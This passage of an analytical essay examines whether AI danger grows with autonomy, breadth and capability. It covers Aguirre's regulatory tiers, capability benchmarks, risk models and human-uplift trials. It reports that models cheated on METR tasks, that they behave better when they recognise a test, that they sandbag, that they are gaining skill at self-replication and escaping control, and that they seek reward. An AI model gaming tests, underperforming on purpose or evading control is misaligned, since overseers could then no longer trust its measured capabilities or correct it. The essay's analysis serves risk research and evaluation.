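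Experiments have not settled the matter. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found more grader-pleasing later in the training of one OpenAI model, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in an open model. Both studies compared stages of training rather than narrower and broader training.

### Where autonomy, breadth and capability meet

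Aguirre argues that the risk is greatest when a system combines high autonomy, generality (breadth) and intelligence (capability), by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. He argues that this combination makes people so effective, and would let AI replace them completely. The Singapore Consensus later adopted his account.

He would regulate systems by how many of the three properties they have in strong form. Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Breadth is strong if the system has a wide scope, can do tasks it was not specifically trained for and can learn new ones. Capability is strong if the system matches human experts at what it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. The requirements rely on safety cases, which are documented arguments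 that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, plus features such as a permanent kill switch |
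| RT-4 | Any that also exceed 10²⁷ computing operations in training or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ban on the top tier would last until countries agreed to lift the limit on computing power.

Because regulation takes time, Aguirre would start with liability law, which determines who pays for harm. Companies are normally liable if they were at fault. For systems strong in all three properties, he proposes strict liability, which makes developers responsible for harm by default, as owners of wild animals already are. Liability would also be joint and several, meaning that everyone responsible for the system would be liable and would have to divide the liability among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

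A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it came with guarantees of safety and control. Systems trained and run with much less computing power than the caps allow would also qualify. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to limit a system's capability, breadth or autonomy. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would remain under its existing rules.

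Counting properties is a crude way to rank danger. Aguirre lists MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, as strong in both breadth and capability, which would put it in RT-2. GPT-4 is strong only in breadth by his examples, which would put it lower, in RT-1, even though a language model has many more harmful uses than MuZero. Aguirre acknowledges a related problem in a note, saying that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

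Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one of the properties tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He therefore exempts passive systems only if they would stay passive even after modest modification. He suggests limiting a model's ability to plan, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do.

### Who puts the parts together

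The virology example is a problem for the three-property account because a person can supply the breadth and autonomy that a system lacks. The invented cases below use the same five-step plan to show how much this can matter. None of the systems has safeguards, and the last three cases involve a person with a 0.9 chance of success at each of four steps and a 0.05 chance at the fifth.

| Who attempts the plan | Chance of success |
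|---|---|
| Specialist system alone | 0.01% |
| Generalist system alone | 8% |
| Five narrow tools at 0.95 each, assembled by a capable person | 77% |
| The same tools, if the person assembles them correctly one time in ten | 8% |
| Person with four strong skills, working alone | 3% |
| The same person with a generalist's help (0.6) at the fifth step | 39% |
| The same person with a narrow tool (0.95) for the fifth step | 62% |

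A capable person with five narrow tools is almost ten times as likely to succeed as the generalist. Someone who lacks only one skill also does better with a narrow tool for that skill than with a weaker general system. Breadth within one system matters most when no capable person is combining the tools, as when a novice does not know which ones to combine or a misaligned system acts on its own.

Breadth may also reduce the number of people a criminal needs. Aguirre points out that someone with enough money could already hire chemists to make a chemical weapon, but would have to find them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. Any of them might refuse or go to the police. A general system that followed orders could remove the need to recruit them, though several narrow tools could do so too for someone who knew how to use them. Breadth would then add attempts to the expected-harm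 product by people who could not have organized a team, but it might help experts little.

If people can assemble broad ability from narrow tools, developers could do it deliberately to make AI safer. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argued that very broad ability does not require one very broad agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, many systems each perform a bounded task, and some of them develop new services when people need them. Together the services could perform as wide a range of tasks as a general agent, without a single agent pursuing its own goals across all of them. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, proposes something similar, with AI components and ordinary software working together in ways that people can monitor. No component would approach general human-level ability, though the whole system might be very capable and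 general.

The safety benefit comes largely from the points where one service hands its work to another. Suppose the five tools in the table hand off their work through four checks, each with an independent 50% chance of stopping a harmful plan. The plan's chance of success then falls from 77% to about 5%. A single agent that does the whole job internally might have no handoffs to check.

The main reply to Drexler is that pressure for efficiency favours integrated agents. With separate services, somebody has to define each task, combine the results and wait for the checks. An integrated agent can track the whole job and change its plan halfway through, so a company that uses one may finish sooner and pay fewer people. Aguirre accepts that modular systems might take more engineering effort than one large network. He argues that limits on computing power would make the large network less attractive,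 but governments would have to impose those limits.

Specialized systems can cost less than integrated ones. Aguirre notes that companies were already making smaller, more specialized models from large ones because large models are expensive to run, and that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. But he also notes that a general system lets a company sell to every industry at once, and that developers were turning towards autonomous general agents. Specialized services probably have the advantage in work that people can define precisely and repeat often, while an integrated agent is more useful when nobody can list the steps in advance.

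A system built from bounded services becomes both broad and autonomous if a company replaces the person who directs them with a general AI agent. The system could still be safer than a single model, but only if someone keeps checking what the services pass to one another, even when checking slows the work.

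## How capability, breadth and danger are measured

Testing whether danger grows with capability and breadth requires a separate measure of each. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) proposes definitions precise enough to calculate with. They start from the agent characteristic curve, a graph of how often an agent succeeds at tasks of increasing difficulty. The curve comes from item response theory, a method psychologists use to score test-takers while allowing for how hard each question is.

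### Capability as an area, breadth as a slope

An agent's capability is the area under its curve of success rate against task difficulty. Its breadth, which the paper calls generality, is how steeply the curve falls. A steady agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 on a scale of 10, and none beyond, has an area of 5 × 1 = 5. A patchy agent that solves half the tasks at every level has an area of 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the two are equally capable. Only the steady agent is general in this sense, because its curve drops from 1 to 0 at difficulty 5 while the patchy agent's curve is flat.

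A sharper drop counts as more breadth because, of two curves with the same area under them, the one that falls faster must have stayed high for longer. A person can trust the steady agent with any task below difficulty 5, but the patchy agent might solve a very hard task and then fail a very easy one.

The steepness of the curve measures breadth only across the tasks the testers chose. A chess program tested only on chess puzzles could have a perfectly steep curve. If half the tasks were legal questions, the same program would fail half the tasks at every level, and its performance would look patchy. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their measure does not capture performance across very different kinds of problem.

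Both measures also depend on how testers number the levels of difficulty. If they stretched the harder half of the scale to run from 5 to 15, the steady agent's area would still be 5, but the patchy agent's would rise to 7.5, making it seem more capable even though neither agent had changed.

### Control and risk on a grid

Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate how such measures might relate to risk with an agent that moves around a grid, one cell at a time, and has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal. Some cells are pits that the agent cannot leave. A grid's difficulty is 1 minus the chance that an agent moving at random would reach the goal in time.

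Risk is the chance that the agent falls into a pit, averaged over all the grids. Control is how predictable the agent's own movements are, which is different from people's control over the agent. For a single grid, the formula is:

control = H_max − H

Here H is the entropy of the cells the agent is expected to visit, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and H_max is the highest possible entropy. The agent's overall control is the average over the grids where its chance of success is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small failure rate the tester chooses.

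Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more control lowers risk. If control rises, entropy in the successful grids must fall. The agent is then less likely to stray from the path to the goal, and so less likely to enter a pit.

However, the argument averages control over only the grids where the agent succeeds, but averages risk over all of them. An agent cannot both fall into a pit and reach the goal, so its risk in the grids that count towards control is no higher than δ. Most of the danger may lie in the other grids. Suppose two agents succeed in the same 60 of 100 grids. The first wanders on its way to the goal in those 60, and wanders harmlessly in the other 40 until time runs out. The second walks straight to the goal in the 60 and straight into a pit in the 40. The second agent has more control and the same capability and breadth, but its risk is 40%, while the first agent's is zero.

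Predictable movement does not guarantee safety in the successful grids either. An agent that alternates between two safe routes has less control than one that always walks along the edge of a pit and occasionally slips.

The claim could still hold for most agents that people would build, because training an agent to reach a goal may also teach it to avoid pits. The paper defines its measures but reports no experiment on how they relate to risk. On breadth, it says that safety guarantees take longer to construct for a general system, but that people can at least rely on such a system to do easy tasks. The paper also accepts that more deliberate action makes a system safer only if its goals are safe.

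### Current measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. The index's statistical model lets Epoch compare AI models that have never been tested on the same benchmarks.

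Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The highest score as of November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI has found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

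*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and uses the times from successful attempts to estimate each task's length. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

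METR also publishes an 80% horizon, read from the same curve. The closer the two horizons are, the steeper the curve, so their ratio gives a rough idea of breadth in Burden and Hernández-Orallo's sense. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026, and the last column below gives the ratio.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
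| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's at a 50% success rate but shorter at 80%, so which model is more capable depends on how reliable it has to be. The difference may be partly noise, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons can indicate breadth only within METR's tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

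These models are no longer the strongest. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

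The index leads to a similar result. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's 19-point lead over GPT-5 would mean almost four doublings, from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes to about 32 hours. However, the two measures are not independent, because both draw on software tasks.

### What a capability score can support

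A rise in a system's score does not show how much more the system can do. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

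Individual models' time horizons are also less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make each model's horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter.

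The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If that is right, researchers can still test whether danger rises with capability, because they only need to put the models in order. They can use rank correlation, a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same models agree. They cannot tell from such data whether danger rises gently or, as Greenblatt expects, steeply.

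Even the ranking of closely matched models can be uncertain. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%.

A system's behaviour can also distort the measurement of its capability. METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The choice of how to count cheating changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, so the measurement does not separate what the model can do from what it tends to do.

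A system can also do worse at real work than its scores on tidy tasks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that 80% horizons extrapolated from the index were 33 times as long as internal figures from OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from Google. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

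Whether benchmarks overstate danger probably depends on the kind of harm. A hacker can see at once whether an attack on a program has worked, much as a benchmark checks an answer automatically. A long fraud against a suspicious company is more like messy office work, so a model's benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well the model would carry out the fraud.

### Why breadth is hard to separate from capability

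Epoch AI also calculates separate index scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A leading model's scores are close together, whereas they would be far apart if it were much stronger in one field than another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, when its overall score was 166. The 6-point gap equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. By comparison, GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are 24 points apart overall.

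Some of this closeness arises because Epoch puts the separate scores on the same scale as the overall score and includes the mathematics and software benchmarks in the overall score. The scores could not show, for example, that AI in general is better at mathematics than at software.

Developers also improve several skills at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers.

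Models do worse on work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November update, in which models designed new tests of AI and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a high score on the usual benchmarks may overstate a model's breadth.

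Separating the effects of two properties takes far more data when they rise together. Suppose capability and breadth had a correlation of 0.95 across models, an invented but plausible figure. To estimate the effect of each on danger, a researcher would need about ten times as many models as if the two were uncorrelated, because the required number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.95²). There may not be that many models to study. Training compute, which some laws treat as a stand-in for capability, does not solve the problem, because developers use it to make models both more capable and broader.

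Specialized systems could help separate the effects of capability and breadth, since some are very capable in one field and useless in most others. But the index is designed to measure general ability, and Epoch AI warns that specialized models may score low even if they are very capable in their own field. A low score could therefore mean that a system is weak, narrow, or both. If danger rises with the index, researchers cannot tell from that alone whether capability or breadth is responsible.

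### Measuring danger in pieces

Danger is harder to measure than capability or breadth, because expected harm includes harms that have not happened yet. Expected harm is a product of factors, and researchers mostly measure one factor at a time.

Skill tests help estimate the chance that an attempt to cause harm would succeed. Testers often remove a system's safeguards to measure the most it could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A more dangerous model could not score higher on ExploitBench, because 100% is the maximum. Neither result measures how often people would attempt such attacks or how often the released model would help them.

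The cost of a successful attack can be easier to interpret than a score, because it gives some indication of which criminals could afford one. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser in an offline experiment, for about $1,000 each.

Propensity tests measure how often a system tries to do harm when given the chance. The result depends on how tempting the situation is. If a model misbehaves in 20% of test runs, and a comparable temptation arises once in every 100,000 real tasks, it would misbehave in about two of every million tasks. Most testers don't know how often such temptations arise, so they can compare models more easily than they can estimate real harm.

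Sometimes a test measures propensity by accident. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, which were not designed to elicit cheating, and judged at least 16% of the runs illegitimate.

Incident counts record actual harm, but they have to be compared with how much the systems are used. If reported incidents triple while use grows tenfold, the rate per use has fallen by 70%. Counts also leave out harm that nobody noticed.

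### Risk models that chain probabilities

Quantitative risk models try to combine these pieces. The invented example below compares the world with and without an AI system. It uses the terms of Murray and colleagues' method, which comes from the nonprofit SaferAI.

| Invented yearly figures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts by each | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
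| Successful attacks | 20 | 54 |
| Damage at $1 million each | $20 million | $54 million |

No term has increased more than modestly, but the damage is 2.7 times as high. The AI system accounts for the difference, $34 million a year.

Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose each of the four estimates for the world with AI could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the total could plausibly be wrong by a factor of four, a range of about $14 million to $216 million. If all four estimates are too low by a factor of two, perhaps because the same experts were too optimistic each time, the true total is 16 times the estimate.

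A risk model's comparisons are more reliable than its totals because some errors cancel out. If each successful attack costs $5 million instead of the assumed $1 million, the damage totals with and without AI are both five times too low, but the first is still 2.7 times the second. The model could therefore rank two systems fairly well even if its dollar figures were inaccurate.

A risk model alone is not enough to show that danger grows with capability, because the modeller has to decide how a better test score changes the chance of a successful attack. If the modeller assumes that the chance rises with the score, stronger systems will come out as more dangerous, and that result is only as good as the assumption. Trials in which people attempt realistic tasks with and without AI can provide better numbers for this step.

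### When systems recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell a test from real use, matters most for propensity tests.

Suppose a weaker model attempts harm in 2% of real opportunities and a stronger one in 3%. The weaker model recognizes 20% of tests and the stronger one 80%, and neither attempts harm in a test it recognizes. The weaker model's measured rate is then 1.6% (2% × 0.8), and the stronger model's is 0.6% (3% × 0.2). The stronger model looks much safer in testing, even though it attempts harm 50% more often in real use.

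Testers could correct for this by dividing the measured rate by the share of tests the model failed to recognize. But the smaller that share is, the more an error in estimating it distorts the result. If the stronger model actually recognized 90% of the tests rather than 80%, its true rate would be 6%, twice the corrected figure. Recognition may also make the measured rate too high, if a model treats an implausible scenario as fiction and plays along with something it would refuse to do in a real situation.

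Bengio and colleagues found that models have become better at recognizing tests, and OpenAI has made similar observations. These results suggest that test awareness grows with capability. Newer models also differ from older ones in their training, so the results do not prove that capability is the cause, but the bias is the same whatever the cause.

An AI system that recognizes a test may behave better during it, which would lower the measured rate of harmful attempts. This bias could therefore explain a flat or falling rate more easily than a rising one. Testers can reduce the bias by building tests from records of real work, or by looking for harmful acts in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognize.

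### What an adequate study would require

The simplest study that could separate capability from breadth would train four versions of one base model, one for each combination of lower or higher capability with a narrow or broad range of tasks. The two more capable versions would have to perform equally well on the tasks they share, and so would the two less capable ones. Otherwise, the researchers would again be changing both properties at once. The invented results below show why all four versions are necessary.

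| Invented expected harm | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 2 | 3 |
| More capable | 4 | 12 |

A researcher who compared only the weak, narrow version with the strong, broad one would find six times as much harm from the second, but couldn't tell whether capability, breadth or their combination caused the increase. Comparing all four versions would show that capability doubles the harm from a narrow system and quadruples the harm from a broad one. That would support Aguirre's view that these properties are especially dangerous in combination.

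All four versions would need the same safeguards, tools, permissions, users and opportunities to do harm. The researchers would have to record whether each attempt succeeded and how much damage it did, since a system may attempt harm mainly where it is likely to succeed. They would also need realistic tests and an estimate of how often each version recognized them as tests.

Such a study needs many trials when the harm is rare. Researchers would need about 235,000 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an attempt rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level. Computers can run that many simulated tasks, but trials with human users would have to focus on more common harms. Researchers couldn't run the experiment for catastrophes, so they would have to infer the risk of one from the steps that lead up to it.

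A trial in real workplaces could then test how much harm results when people give better systems more freedom. A company might randomly assign some offices an older model and others a newer one, with identical permissions, and measure the verified damage per task. In a third group of offices, also using the newer model, managers would decide what it could do without review. The difference in damage between the two groups with the newer model would show how much of the harm came from the freedom managers gave it.

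## Tests of dangerous skills and trials with human users

Most of the evidence on how danger changes with capability comes from tests of skill. Testers might ask a model to find the mistake in a failed virology experiment or break into a practice computer network, often with its refusals disabled. A high score means the model could help someone who already had the intent, the materials and a way past its safeguards. It does not predict how many people will try, or how many of them could follow the advice.

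A low score can be more informative than a high one. A model that gets basic virology wrong is unlikely to help anyone misuse virology, but one that gets everything right may still add little if lack of knowledge wasn't what held people back. Developers therefore have to act on inconclusive results. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic did so in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution.

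A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the best work the model could do. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute found that models can do this when told to, but it had not caught one doing so unprompted. Scores can also be too high, for instance if the test questions were in the model's training data.

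Laws and treaties also keep researchers from testing some of the most dangerous work directly. Researchers instead use harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to judge how far the results apply to the dangerous work.

### How far the scores have risen

The institute has tested more than 30 leading systems, and its trends report covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. On its open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%, while the best models of 2022 scored roughly 23%. Models passed the experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored roughly 61%. Their lead was wider on questions about failed experiments, where they scored roughly 83% and the experts scored 44%.

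Hacking scores started lower. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. Two years later, the best completed half. The hacking tasks that models could finish, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubled in length about every eight months. General capability also rose. Models almost never finished hour-long software tasks in late 2023, but by mid-2025 they finished more than 40% of them.

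Some of the skills a system would need to escape its developer's control improved too. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks, the best score rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

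The rise looks smooth when testers average over many tasks or measure task length, and sudden when they test whether a model can do a particular task at all. In 2025, a model tested by the institute completed an expert-level hacking task for the first time. Such tasks typically require more than ten years' experience. Models' advice based on photographs of laboratory work was far worse than a PhD student's until mid-2025, when models overtook the experts.

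The institute's scoring of laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) helps explain how both patterns can be true. Graders score each protocol out of 10, and any protocol that scores below 5 lacks at least one essential component. A model that improves from 3 to 4 and then from 4 to 5 gains one point each time, but only the second gain produces instructions that might work. Steady progress in a skill can therefore abruptly change what someone could do with it, and testers who track only the pass rate will get little warning.

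Despite both patterns, models still failed at some tasks in the field. Bengio and colleagues report that one AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students in 2025 but solved nothing in a professional one. An attack on one of the institute's practice networks has nine stages. Models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely completed the other two.

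Later models have gone well beyond those results. In February 2026, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source software with little or no prompting. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects for Anthropic and reported 6,202 flaws that it estimated to be of high or critical severity. Security researchers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6%. The searches differed in scale, so the two totals do not measure the gain in skill, but the confirmation rate shows that most of the second model's reports were not false alarms.

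### What novices gain at the laboratory bench

Expert-level scores would matter most if the AI systems that earn them could turn beginners into competent practitioners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

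Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They worked without human guidance and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was whether a participant succeeded at all three central tasks.

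| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet alone | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| A typical task, estimated by pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by two and a half. Only nine people succeeded, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. For the three central tasks, a pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.32. If that is the true effect and about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 2,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

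Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The pooled estimate is consistent with a moderate benefit, but an effect much above 2.6-fold is unlikely for these models and these novices.

These results fell well short of the predictions of biologists and experienced forecasters, who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. The predictors overestimated both what beginners could do in eight weeks and how much AI would add.

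Trials of written work have found larger effects. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure when they used AI as when they used the internet alone (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). When success is common, the ratio of odds is much larger than the ratio of success rates. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, this result would mean that about 34% of the AI group did, but if half had succeeded, the figure would be 82%.

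Developers' own trials have given mixed results. Bengio and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's tests connected with Claude Opus 4, models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials had mostly found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used weaker models. The change could mean that more capable models give more help. It could also reflect differences in the tasks and participants, since nobody ran the same trial on each generation of models.

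### Why expert scores did not make experts

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. The novices in Cambridge could use o3 but gained little. The results differ partly because experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details, which a beginner may not know how to do. An expert can also spot a bad answer and ask again.

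The models made mistakes that novices would struggle to catch. They gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents for a task that involved assembling DNA. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones.

Some of the difficulty was in manual technique and visual judgement. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them or what a healthy culture looks like. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. In the UK institute's internal laboratory studies, however, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither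 result is strong evidence about whether using AI more affects success, because keen participants may both ask more questions and practise more carefully.

A model's better test score may barely improve a novice's results in the lab. Suppose, as an invented example, that a step works only if the novice asks the right question (a 0.5 chance), gets a correct answer (0.9) and follows it properly (0.4). The step then works 18% of the time. A model that always answered correctly would raise that to only 20%. If the model also drew the missing details out of the novice, raising the 0.5 chance to 0.9, the step would work 36% of the time, double the original rate.

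Newer models may have removed some of these obstacles. The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Better models, or specialised biology tools, should get sequences and reagents wrong less often. Clumsy handling may persist longer, although advice based on photographs or live video could reduce that too. It is not known whether the models of late 2026 have closed the gap, and higher scores on written tests would not show that they have.

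The trial may also understate how hard the task would be for someone working alone, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But a determined person could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

### Persuasion: model size against training

Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can measure it directly on ordinary people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

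The largest model's initial training used more than ten thousand times as much computing power as the smallest's. The researchers also varied the prompts, gave some models facts about the person they were talking to, and trained some specifically to persuade. One method used a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most.

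| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model added to leading closed models | 0.63 |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.43 |

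Larger models were more persuasive, but later training could matter more. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and differed only in the training OpenAI gave them afterwards. Persuasion rose by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, so a gap as large as the one between these two versions would require about 160 times as much computing power. Grok 3 used an estimated 12 times as much computing power as GPT-4o, yet it shifted opinions by 2.7 points less than the March version of GPT-4o did.

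However, a model can become more capable without becoming larger. OpenAI's extra training may have made GPT-4o better at many tasks, so its greater persuasiveness might still reflect greater capability. A small version of Meta's Llama model provides clearer evidence, because it became more persuasive without learning anything new. When the reward model chose its replies, its effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so this system still depended on a much stronger model.

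The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and many of the added claims were wrong. When told to argue with facts, the March version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have changed people's minds, because telling a large Llama model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

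For this skill, capability contributes to the potential for harm, but a developer's choices about training and prompts can matter more than a large difference in scale. The effect on actual politics may be much smaller than in the experiment, because Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part and it is unclear how many would otherwise choose to have a long political argument with a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues add that getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it.

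### Who puts a skill to use first

An attacker could do more harm with a model that is better at finding software flaws. Whether expected harm also rises depends on whether someone fixes each flaw before an attacker uses it. The example below uses invented timings for one flaw.

| Day on which … | Without AI | With AI | With AI and a 30-day head start for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders find the flaw | 50 | 5 | −25 |
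| Defenders finish the repair | 110 | 35 | 5 |
| Attackers find the flaw | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Days the flaw is exposed | 10 | 25 | 0 |

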